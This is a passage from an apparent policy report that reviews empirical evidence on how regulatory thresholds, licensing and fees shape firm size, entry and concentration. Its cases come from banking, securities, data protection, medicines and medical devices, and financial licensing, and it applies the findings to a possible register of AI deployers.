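The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 originally required US banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on the fees they charged shops for debit card payments, and answer to a new consumer regulator. Banks with at least $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to produce a yearly plan for how they would be wound up if they failed.

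After the act, banks near $10 billion in assets became more likely to stay below that line. Researchers at the New York Fed counted each bank with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion once for each quarter it spent in that range (*Fear of $10 Billion*, Liberty Street Economics, 2016). In the five years or so before the act, 48 per cent of these observations fell below $10 billion, compared with 77 per cent in a similar period after it. The share of banks just under the line that went on to cross it and stay above for a year fell from about 15 per cent to 7 per cent. The researchers found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

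Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, turned this bunching into an estimate of cost. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each bank has a natural size, at which it would earn the most if there were no threshold. Natural sizes thin out smoothly from small banks to large ones, so any pile-up at $10 billion comes from the rule.
2. The rules above $10 billion act like a tax that takes a fixed fraction of a bank's profits.
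3. A bank whose natural size is $10.1 billion gives up almost nothing by stopping at $10 billion. A bank that would naturally reach $15 billion gives up far more than the tax. Somewhere in between is a bank that does equally well either way.
4. The bigger the pile-up, the larger that bank's natural size must be. They put it at $10.97 billion.
5. The cost of the rules must equal the profit that this bank would lose by shrinking to $10 billion.

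In the model, the lost share of profit is 1 − (1 + d)/eᵈ, where d is the natural logarithm of the bank's natural size divided by the threshold. For a bank with a natural size of $10.97 billion and a threshold of $10 billion, d is 0.093 and the cost is 0.41 per cent of annual profits. The same calculation at the $50 billion threshold adds 0.11 per cent, so a $50 billion bank pays 0.52 per cent in all. Banks earn about 1.6 per cent of their assets a year, so its annual profits are about $800 million and the rules cost it $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers.

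Several checks suggest that the rules caused the bunching. Banks did not bunch at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are round numbers with no rules attached, or at $10 billion or $50 billion before the act. After Congress relaxed the act in 2018, the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half, and the estimated cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. The $50 billion estimate is less reliable because few banks are that large. Its standard error is nearly half the estimate, and the New York Fed's researchers found no systematic evidence of avoidance at that threshold.

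The cost estimated from bunching depends on the model's assumption that a bank's funding becomes more expensive as it grows, so its last billion of assets adds very little profit. Under this assumption, a bank can shrink by 9 per cent and lose only 0.4 per cent of its profits. The deployers in the previous section's threshold example made 10 cents of profit on every dollar of sales, whatever their size. If banks' profits were also proportional to their size, the bank at $10.97 billion would lose about 9 per cent of its profits by stopping at $10 billion, and the same bunching would imply a cost more than twenty times as large.

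The assumption is reasonable for banks, which can choose their size fairly freely by changing the interest rate they offer depositors. Alvero and colleagues got similar answers with a different distribution of natural sizes, but they kept the same profit curve. For a young AI deployer, whose sales depend mostly on how many customers have found it, the constant margin may be more accurate. In that case, even a little bunching among deployers could indicate a heavy compliance cost.

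### Why banks' own figures were higher

Banks and their allies had put the cost of Dodd-Frank well above these estimates. Among the published figures that Alvero and colleagues collected, the cost was 9.9 per cent of annual profits in a *Bank Director* magazine survey of ten banks. The American Action Forum, a think tank, estimated 1.8 per cent from official notices of new rules. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis estimated 1.1 per cent from the cost of extra staff, and figures from JPMorgan and Citigroup came to 0.9 per cent.

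Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate such figures to win lighter rules. They probably do to some extent, but these figures and the bunching estimate don't measure quite the same thing. Bunching at $10 billion measures only the cost of the rules that begin there, while a bank answering a survey may well count everything the act made it do. Bunching also measures net cost. If disclosure lowers a bank's borrowing costs, the method subtracts that gain, and a survey respondent might not think to. And if the profit curve is steeper than the model assumes, the true cost is higher than 0.52 per cent. The *Bank Director* survey looks like an outlier. The other three figures are about two to four times the inferred one, and differences in scope could explain part of that gap.

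Comparisons of accounts, by contrast, understate compliance costs. When Alvero and colleagues compared the expenses of banks above and below $10 billion, before and after the act, they found no significant increase in legal, data processing, auditing or staff costs. But banks that expected the rules to be expensive had stayed below the threshold, and the cost of holding more capital does not appear as an expense. An authority could likewise underestimate the cost of its register if it looked for higher legal bills among registered deployers.

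### When the threshold moves

In 2019 US regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, each of which adds a smaller set of duties. The change took effect in 2020, and if the rules cause the bunching, it should have moved with the thresholds.

Banks bunched at different asset sizes after the regulatory thresholds changed in 2019, according to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026), which covers 2016 to 2023. Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion, and afterwards the share was lower. Banks between $80 billion and $120 billion had been spread fairly evenly, but after the change many more of them had assets of around $90 billion. Weaker bunching also appeared below $250 billion.

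The difference between the two new thresholds fits the content of the rules. At $100 billion, a bank becomes subject to supervisory stress tests and liquidity requirements for the first time. At $250 billion, it mostly faces tighter versions of duties it already has, such as a stress test every year instead of every two years. This gives some support for phasing duties in, but the evidence is thin because the smaller steps still produced bunching, and part of the relief for banks between $50 billion and $100 billion came from removing rules.

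There are too few large banks to test this properly. The rate of banks growing past $50 billion roughly doubled after that threshold was removed. Four banks crossed $100 billion before the change and five after it, while two crossed $250 billion before and four after. Pandemic deposits and inflation were enlarging every bank's balance sheet at the time, so the Cleveland Fed researchers draw no conclusion from these small increases. They did not analyse the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it. The crossings do show that the new thresholds did not stop banks from growing.

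Banks also have an incentive to cross a threshold by merging, since a bank that doubles in size can spread the new costs more widely. Alvero and colleagues counted only about two banks a year between $10 billion and $13 billion that took part in a big merger, despite many anecdotes about banks waiting for one before crossing $10 billion.

### Public companies that lower their share value

*Over the Line*, a report by the US Congressional Research Service, points out that a threshold based on bank assets is simple and objective, and leaves little room for gaming. Other measures of size are easier for firms to change.

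Many of the rules for companies listed on US stock markets depend on *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) examined three public float thresholds and found that companies bunch below each one. According to an earlier draft by Ewens and colleagues, companies do this by paying out more cash to shareholders and borrowing to replace it, which lowers the value of the shares without shrinking the business. They also release more bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when float is measured, but not in the third. Investment, profitability and the proportion of shares held by insiders hardly change.

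The researchers started with a published estimate of what it costs a company to carry the wrong amount of debt. They used it, as Alvero and colleagues used lost bank profits, to estimate what the rules cost a company that was indifferent between avoiding them and complying. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog based on an early version of the paper, gives the results in dollars.

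| Public float | What companies below the line avoid | Annual cost for the indifferent company |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller financial and governance reports | $26,000 |
| $75 million | An outside audit of internal controls, and earlier filing dates | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Several reporting and audit duties, for newly listed companies | $743,000 |

The thresholds trigger different rules, so the table does not show how the cost of any single rule changes with firm size. In the published version, the cost of the three rules to companies near the thresholds ranges from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of market value, including costs in future years.

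Here too, the inferred costs were 10 to 70 per cent lower than earlier studies and surveys had suggested. Surveys can be very unreliable. When the Securities and Exchange Commission shortened the deadline for annual and quarterly reports, it used a survey in which 46 companies with a float of about $75 million estimated what the change would cost them. Their answers ran from $12,500 to $5 million. For larger companies, behaviour gave clearer evidence of the cost. From 2007 to 2012, the main reward for staying under $700 million was about fifteen extra days to file, and Ewens and colleagues found no bunching at that threshold.

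For a register, the ease of avoidance is as important as the cost of compliance. A deployer could get below a sales threshold by splitting in two or billing in a different month, while still running the same model for the same customers. A threshold based on what the system can do is harder to avoid through accounting decisions.

### Web suppliers after the EU's data protection law

A rule can also increase concentration by changing what customers want. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, covers anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide revenue. Websites depend on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors and host video, and most of these suppliers process some personal data. When a page loads, the browser contacts the suppliers directly, so researchers can see which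 ones each website uses.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They had mostly kept the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook accounting for the increase.

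Small suppliers lost market share here because a website that could be fined for its supplier's conduct prefers a supplier it trusts to comply, or at least one that nobody will blame it for choosing. Johnson and colleagues found that the change came from the websites' own choices, not from requests for visitors' consent. Sites with a few EU visitors cut more suppliers than sites with many, perhaps because the fine depends on worldwide revenue and a small European audience wasn't worth the risk.

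The same thing could happen to AI deployers if the law made customers answerable for the firms they hire. A register might help, because a customer could check that an unfamiliar deployer is in good standing. It would help much less if customers still had to assess each registered deployer themselves.

By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and the overall level of concentration had returned to where they started. But advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated, after an initial rise of 25.3 per cent that was the sharpest of any category.

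There are two ways to read the rebound. Regulators issued no fines to this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided the risk was small and gone back to their old suppliers, in which case a strictly enforced rule would have had a lasting effect. Or the use of suppliers, which had grown for over a decade, may have kept growing and hidden a permanent loss. Johnson and colleagues put most weight on the first week because the law reaches websites all over the world, which left them without a clean control group. They counted connections, not sales or prices, so they can't say whether anyone paid more.

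Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues found the same direction of change with different data. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, they followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and saw concentration rise among web technology suppliers. Even sites aimed at audiences outside the EU, which the law did not bind, reduced their connections to suppliers. This suggests that a strict rule in one large market can change which suppliers firms choose elsewhere. It also confirms the problem with control groups, since the sites that researchers might have used for comparison were changing too. A study by Zhuo and colleagues, cited by Johnson and colleagues, found no effect on how networks connect to one another, so the changes seem to have stayed within the market for website services.

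### Benefits, missing entrants and firms far from the line

These researchers all measured costs or market shares, and none measured what the rules achieved. Dodd-Frank would be well worth $4 million a year per large bank if it made another financial crisis noticeably less likely, but we can't tell from bunching whether it did.

Bunching can even be part of a rule's benefit. Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor quoted in the New York Fed's research, suggested that rules which tighten with size could "lean against bank size" where size itself is dangerous. Similarly, if a register covered only AI systems that can break into networks, some deployers would choose a weaker model to avoid registering, and officials would welcome that. Bunching below a sales threshold has this benefit only if risk grows with sales.

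The data don't include firms that never opened. Trebbi and colleagues studied existing firms and did not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system, which newcomers have to pay before they earn anything. Alvero and colleagues could only simulate entry. In their simulation, Dodd-Frank reduces the number of banks by 0.18 per cent, and the share of assets held by banks above $50 billion rises very slightly, even though those banks face the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks shrink to avoid the rules, and fewer small banks open because the business is worth less. Far fewer banks than usual opened after 2010, but near-zero interest rates would have made banking less attractive even without the rules.

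Ewens and colleagues came closest to observing entry, but they studied only existing companies entering the stock market. Among 21,066 firms backed by venture capital, the average chance of listing in a given year after 2000 was 0.95 per cent. Removing all the costs they estimated would raise it to 1.4 per cent. That is a big change for those firms, but it explains only 7.4 per cent of the decline in listings since the 1990s. Removing just the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that introduced the audit of internal controls, would raise the chance only to 0.96 per cent, because many of the candidates were small enough to be exempt. An exemption set well above newcomers' size can evidently protect them from a costly rule.

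The estimates also become less certain away from the threshold. We can infer little about the cost to a bank of $1 billion or $1 trillion from the indifferent bank at $10.97 billion. To get from companies near the three float lines to the median listed company, Ewens and colleagues had to use survey data and audit fees to assume how much of the cost is fixed. They estimated the cost at 4.3 per cent of market value, and other assumptions gave estimates from 2.1 to 6.3 per cent.

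A rule that applies to every firm produces no bunching, however much it costs. If every deployer had to register from the same day, researchers could not use bunching to estimate the cost of registration.

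## Medicines and medical devices: studies before and after approval rules changed

Researchers can compare the markets for medicines and medical devices before and after the rules change, even when they cover every firm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has requirements ranging from a plain filing to a full licence. Congress tightened the rules for medicines in 1962, and the FDA has since loosened the rules for dozens of types of device.

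### From a filing to a licence

A company that makes medicines for the US market registers its factory with the FDA and lists the products it makes there. This is registration in the strict sense: inspectors learn where to go, and nobody has judged the products. (Firms that handle controlled drugs such as opioids need a separate registration.)

A new medicine also needs a licence. The company tests the compound on animals, sends the FDA a plan for human trials, runs the trials and submits the results as evidence that the medicine is safe and works. Most candidates fail. Of the trial plans that 15 large American firms filed between 1963 and 1967, 7.1 per cent had led to an approved drug by April 1974.

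In 1976, Congress extended the FDA's powers over medical devices and sorted the devices into three classes by risk. The costs below come from a survey cited by Rogers (2025) in *Regulating the Innovators*.

| Class | Example | What the maker usually does before selling | Average cost of meeting FDA requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Ventilator tubing | Registers the factory and lists the device | No estimate |
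| II, moderate risk | Soft contact lenses | Shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24 million |
| III, high risk | Pacemakers | Wins approval on clinical evidence | $75 million |

Most of the 204 firms in that survey were young companies with an interest in stressing the burden. Banks' own estimates of what Dodd-Frank cost them were much higher than their behaviour implied. The gap between the classes is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

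### The 1962 drug amendments

Before 1962, the FDA reviewed new drugs only for safety, and if it didn't reject a drug within sixty days, the maker could sell it. The system was therefore something between registration and licensing. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug worked and to file a plan before testing it on people. The amendments also ended automatic approval. The average review lengthened from about seven months to 27 months by 1967, according to rough figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978).

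Far fewer new drugs reached the market after the 1962 law. In 1973 Sam Peltzman, the economist who later formalised Stigler's theory, tried to estimate how much of the fall the law had caused. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to measures of earlier demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to the law.

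According to Econlib's summary of his results, the number of effective new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the amendments to 16 a year in the decade after. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that he also concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and had cost consumers an extra $50 million a year by weakening competition. He estimated the net cost of sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300 million to $400 million a year. His forecast covered the total flow of drugs, so it can't distinguish the effect on small firms from the effect on large ones.

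Attributing the whole shortfall to the law was the weak point, because several other things could have reduced the number of new drugs:

- The FDA argued that the drugs lost were mostly marginal ones. Peltzman checked three sets of expert ratings, which classed fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962. New drugs' share of total sales also fell, from 20 per cent in 1957–61 to 5.5 per cent in 1967–71, which would be odd if only the useless ones had gone.
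- Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries. The number of new drugs per research dollar was already falling by about 10 per cent a year between 1954 and 1960.
- Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that introductions would have dropped even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".
- Safety testing had become more elaborate, and companies might have adopted the new tests anyway to protect their reputations.

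Grabowski and colleagues addressed these together by comparing the United States with Britain. British firms worked from the same science and had also experienced the thalidomide disaster, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The table converts their research productivity figures into spending per new drug.

| Research spending per new drug (1963 dollars) | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Increase |
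|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.3 million | $25.6 million | About sixfold |
| Britain | $2.5 million | $6.9 million | About threefold |

If the threefold rise in cost reflects everything except American law, the law accounts for a further doubling. Regressions that assumed American productivity would otherwise have fallen at the faster British rate of 15 per cent a year put the law's effect at a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This answers the objection that the decline began before 1962. It also means Peltzman overstated his case, since more than half of the rise in cost had other causes.

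Most of the flaws in the British comparison make the estimate too low. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British firms that sold in America had to meet American rules, so regulation probably caused part of the British decline too. A more serious problem is that the British productivity figures begin only in 1960, leaving just two years to compare the countries before the law. The estimate would also include the effects of anything else that changed only in America around 1962.

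### Which drug companies lost

The doubled cost seems to have hurt small firms more than large ones. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), counted the firms that introduced new drugs in each of three five-year periods.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
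| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The four largest firms doubled their share of new-drug sales, while their share of all drug sales hardly changed. Overall market concentration in 1971 did not reflect this shift because most sales still came from older products. The last period included only 76 drugs, so a few big successes could have changed the figures considerably.

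Grabowski and Vernon thought that large multinationals coped better partly because they could sell a drug abroad while the FDA was still considering it. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain had already gone on sale in America. By 1972–74, nearly two-thirds went on sale in America later than in Britain, or had not gone on sale there at all. A small firm could have licensed its drug to a foreign company, but finding a partner and agreeing terms would have reduced the gain.

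*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) provides better evidence on firm size. It again uses British productivity trends as the control, but estimates the effect separately for firms with different research budgets. Small American firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms lost only a little productivity, and the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for it. The rules therefore entrenched the largest firms, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts.

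Large firms also got faster answers. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues examined 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They traced most of the advantage to reviewers' familiarity with large firms from earlier applications and to reviewers favouring early treatments for a disease because patients were pressing for them. Officials can therefore favour incumbents even when industry has not captured the agency. The familiarity effect grew when two firms merged, which suggests that a company can gain a better relationship with the agency by buying another firm.

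### Devices moved to a lighter class

The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, which lets researchers see the effect of loosening a rule. Rogers studied 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, which replaced full approval with a comparison to an earlier device, and several dozen that moved from Class II to Class I, which left little more than registration.

Rogers compared each type with three sets of devices that were not reclassified at the time: devices with similar earlier records, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. Before the change, the groups followed parallel trends. Manufacturers also could not easily predict the timing, since the decision on contact lenses took nearly a decade.

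Replacing full approval with a comparison had by far the larger effect. Patent filings and new devices rose by 140 to just over 300 per cent, depending on the comparison group, and other inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often. The number of firms submitting their first device rose by 600 per cent, but from only 0.1 firms a year, so a typical device type went from one newcomer a decade to about seven.

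Firms that had spent the least time in FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the most experienced. This fits the idea that knowing how to deal with a regulator is an asset that newcomers lack. Rogers also checked whether the new firms were subsidiaries of big companies. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was a subsidiary, and half were founded in 2011 or later.

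Firms that already had devices on the market still supplied most of the additional ones, although inexperienced firms gained most in proportion. Commenting on an earlier draft, Fiedler noted in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that newcomers supplied only about 30 per cent of the additional devices.

Moving a device from comparison to registration had smaller effects on innovation. Patents rose by 62 per cent, which was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison, and the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 per cent, which was significant. But outpatient procedures that used the devices became 32 per cent cheaper when Rogers had a language model match devices to procedures, and about 13 per cent cheaper when human coders did the matching, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Prices hardly changed after the switch from full approval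 to comparison, though Rogers could link only three device types to procedures in that group.

Rogers was surprised to find that hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61 to 71 per cent after the move to bare registration. Deaths also appear to have fallen, from a very low base of 0.2 a year for each device type. The proposed explanation is that deregulation increased makers' legal liability by removing a defence. In the 1990s, a maker that had passed a Class II review could often cite the review when injured patients sued.

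Two further results support this explanation. Large firms, which have assets to lose, improved safety more than small ones. When the FDA deregulated another group in 2015, after the defence had already gone, safety did not change.

The results for devices moved out of full approval were less reassuring. The findings on harm were mixed, and the preferred comparison suggested a rise in hospitalisations. Devices that had been on the market longer did better. Rogers estimates that the risk of added harm disappears once a device type is about 30 years old for a move out of Class III, and 63 for a move out of Class II. Those ages are only rough, because they come from fitting a straight line through a small number of cases.

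The FDA also chose devices it already considered relatively safe, so deregulating other devices might not have had the same result. The age finding raises a concern when applied to AI deployers, because the capabilities that worry officials are new. The liability finding does too, because a small deployer with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying damages, and the victims of a network break-in may never learn which deployer's system was responsible. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check on them.

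### The cost of going first

A newcomer with a new kind of product may have to teach the regulator how to judge it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first maker of a new type of high-risk device spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review than the second, or more than 28 months compared with about 21. Stern estimated that the delay cost more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

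Earlier studies of drugs had found the reverse, an advantage for early movers. For devices, the delay discouraged smaller developers from going first, according to the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern suggests that the agency promptly publish guidance on the evidence it wants from applicants, which would be inexpensive. An AI deployer waiting for approval of a new use would face a similar delay, and competitors could copy its application if it succeeded.

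### Letting newcomers rely on old evidence

The FDA can clear a Class II device by comparing it with an earlier product because it has already accepted that product. The 1984 Hatch-Waxman Act gave drugs a similar route. Before then, a company that wanted to copy a drug approved after 1962 often had to repeat the original trials or find published ones, so the end of a patent was not enough to bring in competitors.

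Under the act, the maker of a generic drug shows that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that the body absorbs it at about the same rate and to the same extent. It then relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. Blau, Lyman and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy*, describe the act's purpose as balancing the exclusive rights of the original drug's maker against competition from generics. The act therefore also lets the original maker recover some of the patent life it lost in testing, and bars others from relying on its data for several years.

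The Congressional Budget Office reported in 1998 that nearly all top-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic competitor, up from about 35 per cent in 1983. Generics made up 19 per cent of all prescription drugs sold in 1984, counted in units such as tablets and capsules, and they now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. The federal act was not the only cause, because state laws that let pharmacists substitute generics also contributed. But the regulator cut the cost of entry while keeping its safety standard, which no size exemption can do. A register of deployers could do the same by accepting a security assessment once and letting every later deployer with the same model and set-up refer to it.

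Colchicine shows what can happen when the first firm to comply gets exclusive rights. Doctors had used this plant extract against gout for centuries, and several American companies sold it cheaply without FDA approval because the drug was older than the approval law. In 2006 the FDA began pressing the makers of such drugs to get approval or stop. URL Pharma ran the trials, won approval in 2009 for its brand Colcrys, and received three years of exclusivity for gout attacks and seven for a rare inherited fever. Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that the price rose from 9 cents to $4.85 a pill. Later in 2010 the FDA told the unapproved makers to stop.

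Patients did get some benefit for the money. The trial showed that a low dose works about as well as the traditional high one, with fewer side effects, and the new label warned of dangerous combinations with other drugs. The harm to competition came from the exclusivity. A publicly funded trial with results open to every maker would have produced the same knowledge without a monopoly.

### Flat fees, waivers and exit

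The FDA charges for registration as well as for reviews. In fiscal year 2025, every registered device factory owed $9,280, whatever its sales. That is about 1.5 per cent of sales for a firm that sells $600,000 a year and 0.003 per cent for one that sells $300 million. The agency can waive the fee only for firms that have sales of $1 million or less and can show financial hardship, such as bankruptcy.

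It discounts reviews for smaller firms. A Class II review cost $24,335 in 2025, but a firm with sales of up to $100 million paid $6,084, and a firm below $30 million paid nothing for its first full approval application. These discounts lower the fees for entering the market but not the yearly charge. They are also small next to the cost of gathering the evidence, if the $24 million figure is roughly right.

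Fees for generic drug makers rise more gradually. Since 2017, a company with 20 or more approved generics has paid the full yearly fee, one with six to 19 has paid 40 per cent, and one with five or fewer 10 per cent. Companies pay no fee for a factory until the FDA has approved a product made there.

Casey Mulligan reports in *Peltzman Revisited* that generic entry rose and consumer prices fell after the 2017 law. Mulligan estimates that easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but that consumers' gains from competition outweigh this loss. The law changed the review process as well as the fee scale, so these effects cannot be attributed to the fee scale alone.

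There is much less evidence on exit, because most of these researchers counted new firms and products, not closures. The closest example is from the spring of 2020, when many American distilleries registered as drug factories so that they could make hand sanitiser. On 29 December the FDA announced that registered makers of non-prescription drugs owed a new annual fee, which came to $14,060 for most of them. Distillers who had given much of their sanitiser away protested, and the health department cancelled their bills two days later. That was too soon to show how many would have left the register, but the fee made no allowance for firms whose regulated activity was a sideline, as it would be for many AI deployers.

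### Europe's stricter device rules

The EU made its rules stricter, the opposite of the reclassifications that Rogers studied. Its Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a *notified body*, a testing organisation designated by a national government. The regulation requires more clinical evidence than the old rules, and it moved much medical software out of the lowest class, where makers had certified themselves.

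Lawmakers gave no permanent exemption to devices already on sale, so even products with decades of use behind them need new certificates. Unlike in the worst case of the free-entry model, incumbents therefore can't avoid the cost permanently, but they did get more time. In 2023 the EU postponed the original deadline of May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that the maker had applied by May 2024. A company with a new device needs a certificate before it can sell it. Each postponement kept old products on the market but also lengthened the incumbents' head start.

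A shortage of notified bodies made the problem worse. Only about 20 were ready when the rules took effect, and small manufacturers struggled to find one that would take them before the number rose to about 50 by 2025. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, more than half of the companies that answered planned to cut their product ranges. This is weak evidence of what companies later did, because the survey recorded plans and the industry was lobbying for relief. But the EU was concerned enough about shortages to require manufacturers, from January 2025, to give six months' warning before they stop supplying a device whose absence could seriously harm patients.

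The regulation makes one sensible allowance for small firms. Every manufacturer needs a qualified person responsible for compliance, but a firm with fewer than 50 employees may use an outside expert instead of hiring one. This costs the firm less than a salary and doesn't lower the standard.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider revision. It would end the five-year limit on certificates, which makes firms pay for renewal even when the device has not changed, and reduce notified bodies' fees for the smallest manufacturers. Both changes would cut recurring fixed costs, but neither would help a newcomer gather its first clinical evidence. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it.

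## Financial services: entry and exit under licensing

Financial regulators mostly license the firm, not its product, and keep supervising it afterwards. A register of AI deployers would have to work the same way, because a deployer can change what its system does from one week to the next. Several countries have recently tightened or split their financial licences, and the number of firms sometimes collapsed, but it is hard to establish why.

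### New American banks after 2010

A new US bank needs a charter from a state or federal authority and deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The median state charges $3,000 to file but requires $1.5 million in starting capital, and a bank in New York City may need more than $30 million.

Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, counted more than 130 new banks a year on average between 1976 and 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Many people blamed regulation, since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. In 2009 the FDIC had also extended how long a new bank must follow its filed business plan, from three years to seven.

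But interest rates had fallen almost to zero, which especially hurts new banks. An old bank still earns interest on loans it made when rates were higher, while a new one starts with few loans and lends much of its money overnight to other banks. New banks' interest margins therefore track the central bank's rate closely. The correlation is 0.92, compared with 0.27 for banks with more than $1 billion in assets.

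To separate the two causes, Adams and Gramlich modelled whether a bank would open in each American county in each year, using the interest rate and local population, income, unemployment and credit records. The model also includes an indicator for the years from 2010 on, which captures the new rules along with anything else that changed at the same time.

| Economic conditions | Post-2010 switch | New banks the model predicts in a year |
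|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 |
| 2013 | Off | 34 |
| 2006 | On | 9 |

The weak economy alone would have removed 75 per cent of new banks, and the switch alone 94 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because many would-be founders had both reasons to stay out. Adams and Gramlich do not attribute the whole 94 per cent to regulation, since founders may also have become more afraid of risk after the crisis. Regulation by itself could have removed anywhere from zero to 94 per cent of new banks.

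Established banks also cut back sharply on opening branches in new markets, although the longer probation for new banks didn't apply to them, which supports a common cause for both declines. The 75 per cent figure is less certain, though. The interest rate is the same in every county in a given year, so its effect is estimated from only a few dozen annual values. The model also uses the logarithm of the rate, which treats a fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent the same as a fall from 10 to 1. Versions with a linear effect explained less of the decline.

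Later years are a rough test of the interest rate explanation, and they count against it. The FDIC went back to a three-year period in 2016 and the Federal Reserve's rate passed 5 per cent in 2023, about where it had been in 2006, yet the number of new banks stayed far below 100 a year. Regulation may have mattered more than the model could show. But by then firms could also offer loans or payments without becoming banks, which would have reduced demand for charters under any rules.

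### Two tiers for British payment firms

Britain has lighter rules for small payment firms. A firm whose payments average no more than €3 million a month can register as a small payment institution. It needs no minimum capital and does not have to keep customers' money separate from its own, though it may choose to. A firm above the cap needs full authorisation and must meet both requirements. Small firms that issue electronic money have a separate tier, with a cap of €5 million on the average amount outstanding.

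A firm that outgrows the payments cap has 30 days to apply for authorisation if it wants to continue. This is gentler than making it stop at once, but firms can reach the cap while they are still small. A firm that earns 1 per cent of the payments it handles would reach the cap of €3 million a month with only €360,000 in annual revenue. The cost of full authorisation could then take a large part of its income, the same problem that makes banks bunch at regulatory thresholds.

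Authorisation does not guarantee that customers get their money back. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which runs both tiers, found that payment firms that failed between early 2018 and mid-2023 were missing, on average, 65 per cent of the money they owed to clients. Since May 2026 it has required more frequent checks of client money and an annual audit, though firms holding less than £100,000 of client money are exempt from the audit. Because this exemption depends on how much customers could lose, it avoids much of Kaplow's objection to exempting small but harmful firms.

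The FCA approved 35 e-money institutions in 2025, down from 171 in 2020, according to City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance*. Approvals alone don't show whether the regulator became stricter or fewer firms applied.

### New York's crypto licence

New York has required a special licence for most crypto businesses since 2015. An applicant must show that it has enough capital, a compliance officer and a cybersecurity programme, and a licensed firm needs the state's approval before it launches a materially new product. The application fee was $5,000, but preparing the application cost much more.

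Several firms, including Kraken, one of the larger exchanges, left New York rather than apply for a licence. By January 2017 the state had issued only three, to Circle, a Ripple subsidiary and Coinbase, though a few other firms operated under trust company charters. New Yorkers therefore had fewer exchanges to choose from, but they could not lose deposits at FTX's American exchange when it collapsed in November 2022, because it had never served them.

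One avoided collapse is weak evidence that the licence screens well, because the licence also kept out Kraken, which survived. Supervision did not prevent every loss of access either. In the same month as the collapse, a lending programme offered by Gemini, a New York trust company, froze about $940 million of customers' assets. Customers did not get them back until 2024.

In 2020 New York introduced a conditional licence, which lets a newcomer start sooner by working with a fully licensed firm. PayPal got the first one, with Paxos as its partner. But this route gives existing licence holders a say in who enters, and a small firm would have much less bargaining power than PayPal.

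### The British crypto register

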